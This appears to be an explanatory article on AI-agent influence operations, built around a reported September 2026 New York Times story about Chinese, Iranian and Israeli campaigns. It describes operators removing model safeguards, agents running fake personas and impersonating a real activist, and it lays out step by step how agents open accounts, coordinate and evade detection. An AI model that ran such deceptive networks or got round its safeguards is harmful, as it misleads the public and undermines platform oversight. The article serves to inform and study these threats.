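# China's AI-agent influence campaign reported by the New York Times in September 2026

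## What is an influence operation, and what do AI agents change?

On 18 September 2026 the New York Times reported that China, Iran and groups in Israel had used AI agents to run networks of fake accounts on American social media platforms with limited human involvement, according to The Express Tribune's summary, *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's summary, *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026), reports that US intelligence agencies and security researchers traced the Chinese and Iranian campaigns to state-backed groups and the Israeli ones to two private firms.

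An influence operation is an organised effort to shape opinion or behaviour while hiding who is behind it. Governments and political groups ran such operations long before the internet or AI. An embassy that praises its government under its own name is doing public relations, but if its staff post the same praise while posing as a schoolteacher in Ohio, they are running an influence operation. The content need not be false, since a covert network can spread true stories that suit its sponsor.

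Definitions of an influence operation differ on whether it must involve covert activity. The 2026 paper *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* covers efforts that rely "in part or in whole" on covert activity. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses a looser definition in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), where operators "typically" conceal the origin, sponsorship or coordination of what they do. That definition can include one of the document's nine cases, in which staff and contractors used Claude to write for Russian state media outlets that publish under their own names.

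### Fake accounts and the people behind them

In a hypothetical case, a foreign government wants the residents of a harbour town to oppose a new naval pier. It pays a marketing firm, which opens forty accounts on a social network. One belongs to "Carol Denby", a retired school secretary who posts about her garden for three weeks before she first mentions the pier. Her photograph came from an image generator, and nobody of that name lives in the town. The other thirty-nine accounts like her posts, repeat her worries about noise and rents in different words, and argue with real residents who want the pier.

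Carol is a persona, an invented identity with a name, photo and biography that a fake account presents as a real person. Operators used to steal or reuse photographs for this purpose, and AI now lets them fabricate much more. The *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, describes a Russian network that gave its personas matching photos and videos, along with AI-generated biographies and research articles. Only about 200 accounts followed the network's Facebook Pages.

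Meta calls what the forty accounts do together coordinated inauthentic behavior, in which networks of accounts work together under false identities to mislead people. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* reserves the term for sophisticated cases in which false identities are central and the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. If the operators are in a different country from their audience, as in the harbour town case, Meta also calls it foreign interference. Earlier versions of the rules required that the operators primarily seek to manipulate public debate. Meta has since dropped that condition, so operations without a political aim can also qualify.

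Meta removes such networks because they are deceptive and coordinated, whatever the posts contain. It would take down Carol's account even if the pier really were going to be noisy. Much of the search for fake accounts similarly relies on behavioural detection, which means finding them by how they act and connect rather than by what they post. Forty accounts that all opened in one week and always like the same posts within minutes of each other are recognisably fake, however natural their sentences are.

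Once investigators find the accounts, they still have to judge who ran or ordered the operation. This judgement, with the evidence and confidence behind it, is called attribution. The evidence often gets weaker as investigators move from the accounts to the sponsor. In the harbour town, shared internet addresses might show that one operator controls all forty accounts, and a careless login might lead to the marketing firm. Linking the firm to the foreign government would take further evidence, such as a contract or an informant.

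Investigators can often establish only part of who was behind an operation. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news websites to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency, but could not confirm which customers had commissioned the articles. In another case, it linked a network of roughly 300 fake influencer accounts to officials of the United Arab Emirates "with high confidence", and a planning file named senior officials there as the intended recipients of the work. The exact wording of an attribution therefore matters. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) described accounts that "likely originated in China", which is a judgement about where the operators were. The Chinese campaign of September 2026 was described in the press as "state-backed", a stronger claim that still leaves open which ministry, military unit or contractor did the work.

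### From drafting aid to agent

Meta found generative AI in every network of coordinated inauthentic behavior that it disrupted and described in its August 2026 report, so using AI no longer distinguishes one operation from another. Which jobs people still do themselves is more informative, and it divides operations into three levels of automation. At the first level, AI writes and people post. At the second, software posts on a schedule. At the third, agents choose what to do and when.

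When AI writes the posts and people publish them, the model is a drafting aid. An employee of the marketing firm asks a chatbot for forty complaints about the pier, each in a different resident's voice, then logs in to each account and pastes one in. A Kenyan operator whom Anthropic banned worked in much this way. The operator gave Claude the topic, talking points and hashtags, and had it write batches of exactly 50 tweets meant to look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. Some batches came with a button that copied all the posts at once. The operators of the Chinese accounts that OpenAI banned also used a chatbot for drafting. They wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese and asked for posts in English and Chinese, posing as Americans. Using AI this way saves the cost of writers and translators, but people still have to open the accounts, maintain them and answer replies.

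Scheduled posting automates the daily routine. The firm writes a program that requests new complaints every night and publishes them at set hours. In Bangladesh, according to Anthropic, one operator wrote a program that called Claude for fixed batches of 15 headlines, 3 detailed false stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. Further steps turned the text into audio and video, and another script queued the videos on YouTube up to a month ahead. The operator produced at least 300 false stories this way. However, such software can only repeat a fixed sequence. If the town council moves its meeting about the pier from Wednesday to Thursday, the forty accounts will still urge everyone to come on Wednesday.

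An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions with software, without a person prompting each step. The operator gives the model a goal and a set of permitted actions, such as opening a web page, typing into a box or clicking a button. The model chooses an action, ordinary software executes it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose the next action, until it reaches the goal or someone stops it. Many agents also keep notes, so earlier events can affect what they do days later. An agent running Carol's account could read the town's discussion group, find the new date of the meeting, ask her neighbours who is going, and come back an hour later to answer two of the replies, without anyone at the firm specifying those steps.

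The boundaries between the levels are loose. Meta removed an Israeli influence-for-hire operation with 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts. Its automated accounts used an AI model to write comments that fit the posts they appeared under. This is more flexible than posting on a timetable, but the accounts had only one narrow job, making the network's main pages look popular.

People still have a role in operations that use agents. Anthropic describes a group aligned with the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition movement, whose members shared an agent called "Viktor". Its memory files held banned words, approved sources and ways to avoid detection, and it could keep producing content without a person directing each session. The group had the agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold live political conversations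 with his contacts. The agent did much of the work, but a committee approved material and human correctors sent their reviews to managers.

According to The Express Tribune, US officials and researchers called the campaigns in the Times report among the first known cases in which agents powered by Chinese models handled nearly the entire process. A month earlier, Meta had written that it had not yet seen threat actors deploy agents "extensively at scale". Both statements can be true, since the first known cases of a practice may come before its extensive use.

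AI agents first reduce the labour that each extra account requires. *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) explains that older networks of fake accounts needed many people to run them, and that their repetitive patterns helped researchers and platforms find them. An agent can vary its wording and its hours, and respond to what other people write. The Regulatory Review concludes that AI has eroded many of the defenders' advantages. Meta maintains that behavioural detection still works, and reports that it used behavioural signals, technical indicators and network analysis to find the networks it disrupted.

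This disagreement arises partly because the evidence on each side covers different things. The Regulatory Review relies on a study of text, in which AI-generated election disinformation passed for human journalism in more than half of the cases tested. Meta's evidence is about conduct, but it is also incomplete because a platform can count only the networks it caught.

### Models that anyone can download

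The campaigns in the Times report ran on open-weight models. An AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, which a fairly simple program uses to compute each answer. The developers of Claude and ChatGPT keep those files on servers they control. A user sends a request over the internet and receives only the answer. Because every request passes through the developer's servers, the developer can refuse it, check it for signs of misuse or close the user's account.

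Operators can get around this control. According to Anthropic, the Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and Iranian propagandists used foreign phone numbers and connections that disguised their location. But the control does let the developer see operations while people are still building them, sometimes before they post anything.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, modify it and run it on their own machines. The press often calls these models "open source". One Chinese example is DeepSeek, which the Israeli firm IntelEye used for its agents, according to The Jerusalem Post. A downloaded copy runs without any connection to the developer, so the developer cannot see the user's requests, has no account to close and may not know that the copy exists. Removing the model from the download page does not affect copies that people already have, and they do not have to switch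 if the developer publishes a safer version. A licence can forbid influence operations, but the developer would have to identify the operator before it could enforce the licence.

A user who has the weights can also change how the model behaves, for instance by training it further until it stops refusing certain requests. According to The Jerusalem Post, US officials told the Times that developers had altered the models so that the agents could get past safeguards meant to verify users and prevent manipulation. The officials were describing the campaigns as a group.

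Many people use open-weight models through a company that rents out computing power, and that company can cut a customer off even though the developer cannot. Agents also do not need open-weight models. "Viktor", for example, ran on Claude. An operator who runs a private copy of a model escapes the AI developer's supervision, but staff at Facebook, X or TikTok can still look for the fake accounts on their platforms.

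### How far an operation spreads

Automation lets an operation publish more, but the amount it publishes is a poor guide to its importance. The French agency's websites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and Anthropic found little sign that real readers engaged with most of them. To compare how far operations spread, researchers commonly use the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, a researcher of influence operations, published through the Brookings Institution in 2020. *The Breakout Scale* sets out six categories based on observable facts: how many platforms and communities the content has reached, and who outside the operation has taken it up.

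| Category | What has happened to the content | A case that Anthropic placed here in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One | It stays in one community on one platform | Kenyan tweets |
| Two | It spreads in one community across several platforms, or in several communities on one platform | The French agency's news sites |
| Three | It spreads in several communities across several platforms | The Emirati influencer network |
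| Four | Mainstream media amplify it | Russian-directed radio in the Central African Republic |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it | None |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence | None |

The Kenyan tweets circulated only among fake accounts and paid local influencers on a single platform, and Anthropic judged that they reached no real people. An operation in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, was at the other end of Anthropic's ratings. Its Russian-speaking operator used Claude to turn pro-Russian talking points into scripts that Radio Lengo Songo broadcast daily on FM, and Telegram channels and local news outlets spread the material further. Both operators used AI mainly to write, but the Bangui operation reached more people because of the radio station, which the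 Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had created and funded in 2017.

Applying the scale takes judgement. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi videos in Category Three because they appeared on several platforms, but it also reported no evidence that they reached anyone beyond the channels that posted them. Nimmo's wording requires several communities as well as several platforms, so a lower rating would be defensible.

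*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits campaigns that seek to go viral and works less well where wide exposure is unnecessary. The exiled Iranian group's operation, for example, received a Category Two for the spread of its public content. That rating doesn't cover the agent's private messages to the activist's contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, took it for a man they trusted. Even for public posts, a high category shows exposure but not whether anyone changed their mind. DiResta (2026) similarly writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase the quantity and quality of influence campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion remains in question.

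## What did the New York Times report about China's campaign?

The New York Times reported that state-backed groups in China had experimented with AI agents and open-weight models to automate influence activity. Other outlets' summaries of the article include little else about the Chinese campaign. They describe hundreds of agents on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, but that description covers the Chinese, Iranian and Israeli campaigns together. The most vivid details, such as accounts that posed as ordinary Americans, are only about the Iranian campaign.

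What follows is based on these summaries, not on the Times article itself. They appeared between 18 and 20 September 2026 in English, Arabic, Hebrew and Russian. Moneycontrol, an Indian business news site, published one of the few with a passage on China, *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026), which ChinaTechNews reposted. The table sorts the main claims by campaign.

| Claim | Campaigns it describes |
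|---|---|
| The operators experimented with the approach | China's |
| A state backed the operators | China's and Iran's |
| The models were Chinese and open-weight | All |
| Hundreds of agents ran the accounts | All |
| Human involvement was limited | All |
| The execution was relatively crude | All |
| The accounts were on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok | All |
| The accounts posed as Americans and criticised Republicans | Iran's |
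| The agents ran on DeepSeek | IntelEye's |

### The claims about China itself

After a passage on Iran, Moneycontrol notes that details about the Chinese campaign were "more limited", but officials said China experimented with the same basic approach of using agents and open models. In the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, *US Intelligence Dismantles an Iranian Network of "AI Agents" on Social Media* (2026) likewise cites US officials as saying that China tested the same methods. Its headline is unreliable, since the article reports no dismantling.

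"Experimented" could mean that the Chinese operators ran a trial that hardly touched the public, for instance by having agents open twenty accounts and post about football for a month to see how many the platform would remove. It could also mean that they ran a working political campaign, which officials called an experiment because the method was new. Zhukovskaya (2026), a Russian-language summary for the news site Israelinfo, gives the second meaning some support, since it also applies the word "experiments" to the Iranian and Israeli efforts, and Iran's accounts had real followers. If the first meaning is right, "campaign" is too strong a word for what China did.

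The claim of state backing is more serious, and the Times named China in making it, though always together with Iran. The Express Tribune, which carried a summary by the Turkish news agency Anadolu, reports that technology companies, US intelligence agencies and security researchers took part in the investigation. It does not specify which of them traced the Chinese operation. The link between the operator and the Chinese state probably relies on statements by the intelligence agencies, which seldom publish their evidence for such claims.

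The outlets also differ on what the state backed. The Express Tribune and The Jerusalem Post describe the actors or groups as state-backed, while Moneycontrol describes the efforts that way. The difference may be just loose paraphrasing, but it affects how responsible Beijing would be for the campaign. A contractor that depends on government work is state-backed, but it could still test AI agents on its own initiative, hoping to sell the result to an official later. The Chinese state would then have backed the firm without ordering this campaign.

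The Times's sources evidently used "state-backed" to mean that a government was involved, not just that a campaign came from China. According to Zhukovskaya, they contrasted China and Iran with Israel, where commercial companies without ties to the state ran the campaigns. But neither The Express Tribune nor Moneycontrol names a Chinese ministry, military unit or company, or gives a level of confidence for the judgement that the state was involved.

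### The claims about all the campaigns

The Times reported that the campaigns as a group ran on Chinese open-weight models. Moneycontrol's line on China also mentions open models, so that part of the claim applies to the Chinese campaign specifically. It is less clear which model the Chinese operators used. Fialkov (2026), in *DeepSeek's AI Agents*, an article for the Israeli trade publication People and Computers, writes that Iran, China and the Israeli firms all used DeepSeek. Other outlets, including The Jerusalem Post, Moneycontrol, Al Bayan and the Israeli news site Walla, connect DeepSeek only with IntelEye. Walla's *The New Bot Army* (2026) reports that IntelEye confirmed using the model. Fialkov probably extended a detail about one company to everyone, and DeepSeek's part in the Chinese campaign remains unconfirmed.

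The use of a Chinese model is also weak evidence that a fake account's operators are Chinese, because Iranian operators and a company in Tel Aviv reportedly used Chinese models too.

Accounts of the models' safeguards vary. Adelson (2026), in *Disturbing and Especially Dangerous*, an article for the Israeli news site Ynet, writes that the operators removed the built-in mechanisms meant to prevent fake profiles and manipulation. Al Bayan says this happened in "a number of cases", and Zhukovskaya writes that the agents had no such barriers. The difference matters for judging the operators' skill, since removing a safeguard takes some deliberate technical work that using a model without one does not. None of the three says that the Chinese operators in particular did either.

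"Hundreds of agents" is the total for all the campaigns, and Moneycontrol, The Express Tribune and Al Bayan don't say how many belonged to the Chinese one. Moneycontrol's headline links "thousands" of fake accounts to Iran and China, but its article uses that word only for the accounts IntelEye controlled. Even for IntelEye, "thousands" may be too high, because its co-founder, Maor Sellek, said the company had bought 10,000 accounts and only about 1,000 of them worked, according to The Jerusalem Post. The Chinese campaign could have involved anywhere from a few dozen accounts to thousands.

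The outlets disagree most about how much of the work people still did. The Express Tribune and Moneycontrol report limited human involvement. Adelson's first news flash, *New York Times: Iran, China and Private Companies from Israel Operate "Bot Armies"* (2026), claims that the accounts operated without any human contact. In a longer article an hour later, Adelson calls the campaigns "fully autonomous" but then writes that they ran almost without human involvement. Al Bayan more cautiously describes AI that can carry out several parts of a campaign, from opening accounts to replying to other users.

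The claim that agents ran the entire process cannot be literally true, because someone had to choose a model, connect it to the software that operates the accounts, and decide what the campaign was for. In IntelEye's case, people also bought the accounts, a step the agents supposedly handled themselves. The Express Tribune's phrase "nearly the entire process" is therefore safer, but it describes the campaigns as a group. How the Chinese operators divided the work between people and agents is unknown.

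Several outlets repeat the judgement that the campaigns were crude. The Express Tribune calls them "relatively crude", Zhukovskaya calls them "still clumsy", and Al Bayan attributes a similar view to security researchers, who thought the campaigns mattered mainly as a sign of where such efforts were heading. "Crude" could mean that the posts were stilted, that the accounts were easy to spot, or that real users did not respond. The only specific admission concerns IntelEye, whose agents left comments to boost engagement and, by Sellek's account, did not do it very well. The general judgement does not establish how capable China is, since skilled people can run a crude early test.

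### Platforms, audiences and messages

The Express Tribune, Moneycontrol, Al Bayan and Israelinfo name no platform, audience or message for the Chinese campaign.

The Times named Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok as platforms used by the campaigns as a group. The list may be incomplete, because the Express Tribune introduces it with "including". The summaries don't place the Chinese accounts on all four platforms, and the Chinese campaign may have used only one of them.

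**Audiences.** If the Chinese operators did use these platforms, they were probably addressing people outside mainland China, where the government blocks Facebook, Instagram and X, and TikTok's parent company offers a separate app. The audience could have included many different groups, such as Americans, Taiwanese voters and Chinese speakers living abroad. The reports of accounts that claimed to belong to Americans in large cities are about Iran. The Express Tribune refers to "US social media platforms", but that describes the platforms, and most of their users live outside the United States.

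According to Adelson, people in Washington feared above all that someone would use the new technology widely to sway American opinion before the November 2026 midterm elections. That fear about the future is not evidence that the Chinese accounts had addressed American voters or discussed the elections.

**Messages.** The Express Tribune reports that agents in all the campaigns filled the accounts with posts about politics and current events. The Jerusalem Post calls the same material "false information", a stronger claim that may be its own interpretation. IntelEye's accounts, for example, posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, and much of that would be opinion rather than factual claims. Even the general subject of the Chinese accounts' posts is unknown. They may have praised China's government, attacked American politicians, argued about Taiwan or, if the campaign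 was only a technical test, avoided politics.

The figure of nearly 80,000 followers appears to describe Iran's campaign, not China's. The Express Tribune and Moneycontrol give it in a sentence about "AI-generated" or "AI-created" accounts that does not mention a country, but that sentence directly follows the description of Iran's campaign. Al Bayan also places the figure in its discussion of Iran. The same sentence dates the accounts to the first half of 2026, so that period appears to apply to Iran too. The only timing given for China is "in recent months", a phrase that covers every campaign. The four summaries do not report how many Chinese accounts there were, what language they used, how many followers they had or whether any platform removed them.

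### The sources behind the claims

Eight outlets carried the story, all drawing on the same Times article, so their agreement that China took part is not independent evidence of its involvement. Their differences, such as those over DeepSeek and the degree of autonomy, more likely come from translation and summarizing than from new reporting.

The Times's sources were US officials and security researchers. The summaries name two outside experts but cite them only on the technology in general, not on the Chinese campaign. Kyle Crichton, a fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the Times that agents can blend in and look more like human users. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, explained why developers have less power to stop the misuse of open models. Moneycontrol and Al Bayan attribute their statements about China's experiments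 to unnamed officials.

The Israeli part of the story is better supported than the Chinese part. Sellek acknowledged that IntelEye had run the accounts with DeepSeek, although he called the work defensive research, and Meta said that it had detected and removed most of them, according to Moneycontrol. The company and the platform confirmed the basic facts independently of US officials. This supports the quality of the Times's reporting in general, but it does not confirm what the officials said about China. In the summaries, no Chinese operator makes a similar admission and no platform comments on the Chinese accounts.

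US officials and the investigators they worked with judged that the Chinese state backed the campaign. That is plausible, but outsiders cannot test it from these outlets' summaries, which include no list of account names, sample of posts or dataset. With even a short list of accounts, researchers could look for archived posts, compare the dates on which the accounts opened and check for links with known Chinese networks. US officials have an interest in publicising a rival government's operations, but they may also have good evidence that they cannot release without exposing how they obtained it. The inclusion of private companies from Israel, an American ally, is some evidence that officials were not simply compiling a list of adversaries' misdeeds.

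### Replies from China

The Express Tribune, Moneycontrol and Al Bayan all report IntelEye's defence of its work, but none includes a response from the Chinese government or a Chinese model developer. Beijing or the developers may still have responded. The Times may have printed a reply that the summaries left out, and the summaries predate any statement or correction issued after 20 September.

Chinese diplomats did answer a similar charge three years earlier. In September 2023, Microsoft researchers said they had found what they believed was a network of fake, Chinese-controlled accounts that used AI to try to influence American voters. Dawn's *China using AI to sway US voters, alleges Microsoft* (2023) reports that a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington called such accusations "full of prejudice and malicious speculation" and said that China advocates the safe use of AI.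 The spokesperson rejected the accusation as a whole and, in the part Dawn quotes, did not discuss any particular account. A more detailed rebuttal would have been difficult in 2026 because the charge, as the summaries relay it, identifies no Chinese account, post or agency.

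## How do AI agents run a network of fake accounts?

Running a network of fake accounts involves six jobs: obtaining the accounts, giving them personas, choosing conversations, writing posts and replies, coordinating the accounts, and adjusting to results. Agents can do part of each job. In the campaigns that companies have documented, AI contributed most to the middle jobs, which are repetitive and involve small decisions, while people chose the aims and obtained the accounts.

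| Stage | What an agent can do | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining accounts | Fill in registration forms, or take charge of accounts that people have bought | How many accounts to get, and whether to buy them |
| Giving them personas | Write biographies, request pictures and keep notes on each character | Which audience to address, and whom it would trust |
| Choosing conversations | Read posts, then like, share, answer or ignore them | Which topics, places and public figures matter |
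| Writing posts and replies | Write to suit the persona and the discussion | What position to take |
| Coordinating accounts | Support each other's posts and divide up themes | Which accounts to promote |
| Adjusting to results | Compare posts and repeat what drew a response | What counts as success, and when to stop |

The summaries of the New York Times report don't describe these stages for the Chinese campaign, so the examples below come from better documented operations and from experiments.

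### Obtaining accounts

An agent opens an account for Carol Denby, the invented school secretary from the harbour town, by loading the platform's registration page, working out which boxes to fill, entering a name and birth date, and reading the next page to see whether the form went through. If the platform sends a code to a phone or an email address, someone has to give the agent access to that phone or address. The platform may still close the account a few minutes later.

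According to The Jerusalem Post, the Times said that the agents opened their accounts autonomously, and Adelson also writes that they opened the fake profiles themselves. This is wrong about IntelEye, which bought its accounts and then handed control of them to agents. Its co-founder, Maor Sellek, says it had to buy ten accounts for every one that worked. The claim may still be true of the Chinese or Iranian campaign, whose operators have not explained where their accounts came from.

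Adelson also writes that IntelEye used agents to take over a thousand accounts. In Sellek's more specific version, the firm bought the accounts first, so "take over" may not mean hacking.

Operators can buy fake accounts without using AI, and the market for them is large. NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-affiliated research centre, repeatedly tests how easily people can buy fake engagement. In a test of seven platforms, more than 30,000 fake accounts delivered over 100,000 interactions, and the centre concluded that such services remain cheap and easy to get. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to be stored until they were old enough to be useful. Meta discusses these accounts under fraud and does not connect them to politics, but it also found an influence operation, run from France and Spain, in which some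 of the fake profiles appeared to come from account farms.

Chinese operators may have little use for agents in creating accounts. The research firm Two Six Technologies studied X data from 2024 to 2026 and found that Chinese and Russian operators reuse older accounts for new campaigns instead of having AI agents create new ones, according to Cyber Security News. The study covers only X, and only accounts that its method could identify, so it doesn't rule out a Chinese experiment with agents that open their own accounts. But it suggests that such an experiment would be unusual.

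### Building personas

A bought account comes with a name and perhaps some old posts, which may not suit its new purpose. An agent can write a new biography, get matching pictures from an image generator, and save the details in a file. It then reads the file before every post to avoid contradictions, such as a character mentioning her grandchildren in May after saying in March that she has no family. Human operators need such notes too, and they confuse characters more easily as they handle more accounts.

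One commercial operation used Claude to help maintain more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook for paying clients in several countries. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) reports that the operator used Claude to create a persona with its own political leaning for each account and to keep the personas consistent across the two platforms.

Pictures used to be harder to keep consistent than text, because a person who stole a stranger's photograph could seldom produce another from a different angle, and almost never a video. Meta describes a network that promoted a party in Armenia's June 2026 election and also addressed Armenians living abroad. It attributes the network to ANO Dialog, an organisation linked to the Russian state. One account belonged to "Ani", a probably AI-generated 25-year-old who supposedly moved between Berlin and Yerevan and shared frank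 opinions about Armenia. The network's AI-generated videos matched its generated profile photos, which Meta says would once have taken significant manual effort.

Software could produce Ani's face and biography, but someone had to decide to target Armenians in Germany. Chinese operators whose accounts OpenAI banned also did this kind of planning. One of their internal reports, which OpenAI describes, covered only Facebook. It recommended trustworthy personas with daily lives, who would post about lifestyle and current affairs to establish themselves, then interact with one another's accounts to spread the chosen narratives. The operators had also studied Facebook's groups, hashtags, advertising tools and recommendation system. An agent could carry out much of that plan. From what OpenAI describes, the operators used AI to support their planning but did not let it decide how to run the accounts.

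### Choosing a conversation and writing the reply

Suppose Carol's agent opens the town's discussion group and finds four new posts. A neighbour has lost her dog, someone has made a joke about the mayor, a fisherman complains that the pier will block his mooring, and a shopkeeper defends the pier. The agent's software gives the model these posts along with Carol's notes and the aim of the campaign. The model returns an action for each post. It might ignore the joke, give the fisherman's complaint a like, ask the shopkeeper whether he has thought about the noise, and offer sympathy about the dog to make Carol seem like a neighbour. Ordinary software then does the clicking and typing.

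According to Anthropic, the commercial operation with more than 100 accounts used Claude to decide whether an account should like, share, comment on or ignore a post, based on the client's political objectives. Claude also wrote replies in the appropriate language, drafted prompts for image generators and evaluated the resulting pictures. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones. No post went viral, but the operator seems to have wanted steady, long-term engagement, mostly in support of moderate political views.

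Anthropic described the case in April 2025, 17 months before the Times article, so letting a model choose what fake accounts do was not new. US officials and researchers claimed only that using Chinese models for nearly the whole process was new. Anthropic called the earlier operation semi-autonomous, and people supplied the clients and their objectives.

Operators can automate replies without giving a model this much choice, as in the Israeli for-hire network of more than 1,200 accounts that Meta removed. Meta calls the network's setup "fairly sophisticated". The model had to write relevant comments on the main accounts' posts, but it didn't have to choose which strangers' posts to answer, because the network's design determined where the comments would go.

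At the other extreme, operators can use AI to write the software but not to run the accounts day to day. According to OpenAI, the Chinese operators mentioned above asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. Such code can run without a model and costs almost nothing to operate, but somebody has to rewrite it when a platform changes its pages.

An agent that picks its own conversations will sometimes pick badly. If the shopkeeper's defence of the pier were sarcastic, Carol might start an argument with someone who already agreed with her. A human operator can make the same mistake, but forty agents with the same model and similar instructions may all make it within an hour. This is a reason for people to check at least some comments before they are posted, although checking reduces the labour that the agents save.

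### Coordinating the accounts

The simplest way to coordinate accounts is to give them different ranks. The Israeli network that Meta reported called its method "Mother-Child". The main accounts, presumably the mothers, posed as local news sources, religious organisations, civic groups and political activists. The children were cruder automated accounts whose comments made the main accounts look popular, which could lead the platforms to show them to more people. About 248,000 accounts followed at least one of the network's Instagram accounts, and about 32,500 followed at least one of its Facebook Pages. The published figures do not separate real followers from fake ones.

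Meta judged that the operation probably had several clients, which would explain its odd mixture of subjects. The network criticised candidates before France's 2026 municipal elections and spread anti-Muslim and anti-immigrant material in France, Britain and Australia. It posted partisan content in Togo and Gabon and attacked the governments of Iran and Angola. A small cluster of bots also joined discussions of New York's mayoral campaign. The network used the same method everywhere and changed only the content. The operators spent about $100 on advertising, so nearly all the promotion came from the network's own accounts.

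Agents could also coordinate without a fixed ranking, by responding to what the others do. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi et al., 2025) tested this in a simulated social network of 50 AI agents. Ten were influence agents instructed to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they had at the start. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election. Half of these leaned towards the campaign's views and half against. In each of 50 rounds, every agent saw recommended posts and chose an action, such as writing a post or sharing someone else's.

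The researchers ran three versions of the experiment, three times each, varying what information the ten influence agents had about each other. In the first, the agents had only their goal. In the second, they also had information about who their teammates were. In the third, they met in a private channel every five rounds and reviewed how their recent posts had done. Each agent then made three recommendations, and a separate agent ranked the five best strategies and sent them back to the group. No person guided any of the choices.

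| Average result | Goal only | Known teammates | Group planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence agents' shares that went to teammates' posts | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Influence agents' comments that went to teammates | 48% | 63% | 65% |
| Original posts that carried the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Shares by ordinary users per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by ordinary users per campaign post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

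Orlando and colleagues emphasise that a list of teammates produced almost as much coordination as group planning. This holds for how the influence agents treated each other, but planning made more of a difference to the effect on ordinary users. Shares per post rose by 0.44 between the first version and the third, and knowing the teammates accounts for about three-fifths of that rise. The size of the remainder is uncertain because each version was run only three times.

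The influence agents had no list of teammates, but 82% of their shares still went to one another. The hashtag probably helped, since at first only they used it. Giving agents a common slogan may therefore produce some coordination that the operator didn't design.

The simulation is weak evidence of how real people would respond, because the "ordinary users" were also language models. More than 80% of the users sympathetic to the campaign adopted its hashtag after seeing it in ten or fewer campaign posts, and real people may be much harder to recruit. One account in five belonged to the campaign, a share that no operator could reach on Facebook. Closer coordination also did not bring the campaign a more varied audience. The study gives better evidence of how the agents behave, since a real operation would also consist of language models following instructions.

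Coordination also made the agents more alike. On a scale where 1 means the same content, pairs of posts by influence agents scored about 0.9 for similarity, compared with about 0.6 for the ordinary users. The agents were also about three times as likely to share the same posts. Investigators could use these patterns to find fake accounts, so an operator whose agents support each other risks having them exposed together.

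In a more demanding test, a capable model still had trouble running a network. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a set of notes on Anthropic's evaluation of its Claude Mythos Preview model, describes two scenarios scored against 70 criteria. Anthropic concluded that the model was more capable than its predecessors but needed substantial human direction for most steps. It could not manage personas and networks effectively by itself, or deliver content in a coordinated way, and outside evaluators agreed. The finished model, which was trained to avoid harm, refused both scenarios from the start, so Anthropic evidently assessed its limits using a version without that training.

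The two results are compatible because the agents in the simulation only had to choose among a few simple actions, after the researchers had built the accounts, the memory and the platform. A real operator has to build and maintain the accounts and memory on platforms that change and whose owners try to block fake accounts. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so its finding may already be out of date.

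### Adjusting to results

An agent can improve during a campaign without any change to the underlying model, because it records how earlier posts performed and reads those notes before writing the next one. If the fake account Carol gets three replies to a warning about noise and forty likes for a photograph of the harbour at sunset, the agent will post more sunsets. After a month, the account might be quite popular but no longer mention the pier, the subject of the campaign.

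People therefore have to decide what the agent should count as success. Likes and shares are easy to measure, but the foreign government wants the harbour town's residents to oppose the pier, and platforms don't report whether they do. Its marketing firm might still prefer to count likes, since they help it justify its fee.

Engagement between fake accounts can also mislead the agents or people running them. In the simulation by Orlando and colleagues, one influence agent's stated reason for repeating a message was that similar ones had already gained engagement. Another shared a post because several teammates had already engaged with it, and reasoned that one more share might help it reach a wider audience. Some of the popularity that guided the agents therefore came from the agents themselves. "Mother-Child" networks have the same weakness. Once the child accounts have commented on everything,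 the operators can no longer tell from the number of comments which posts interested real people.

### IntelEye's defence

Of the campaigns the Times reported, the summaries include an operator's explanation only for IntelEye's. The Jerusalem Post reports that former employees of NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, founded IntelEye, and that its agents joined political discussions before Israel's elections.

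Sellek told the Times that IntelEye "does not operate influence campaigns". He said the firm wanted to learn how people could misuse models with weak safeguards, and how to detect that misuse. He also acknowledged the company should have told the platforms about its testing, according to Moneycontrol's *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts*.

Some of the facts fit this defence. A firm working for a candidate would have little reason to publish posts both for and against Netanyahu, and it is strange for someone selling influence to volunteer, as Sellek did, that the agents were not very successful. But posts on both sides could also inflame an argument or demonstrate the product to customers from either camp. If IntelEye only wanted to know whether DeepSeek would agree to run fake accounts, it could have found out on a private test network. Testing how platforms and real users respond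 does require real platforms, but it means experimenting on those users without telling them, during an election.

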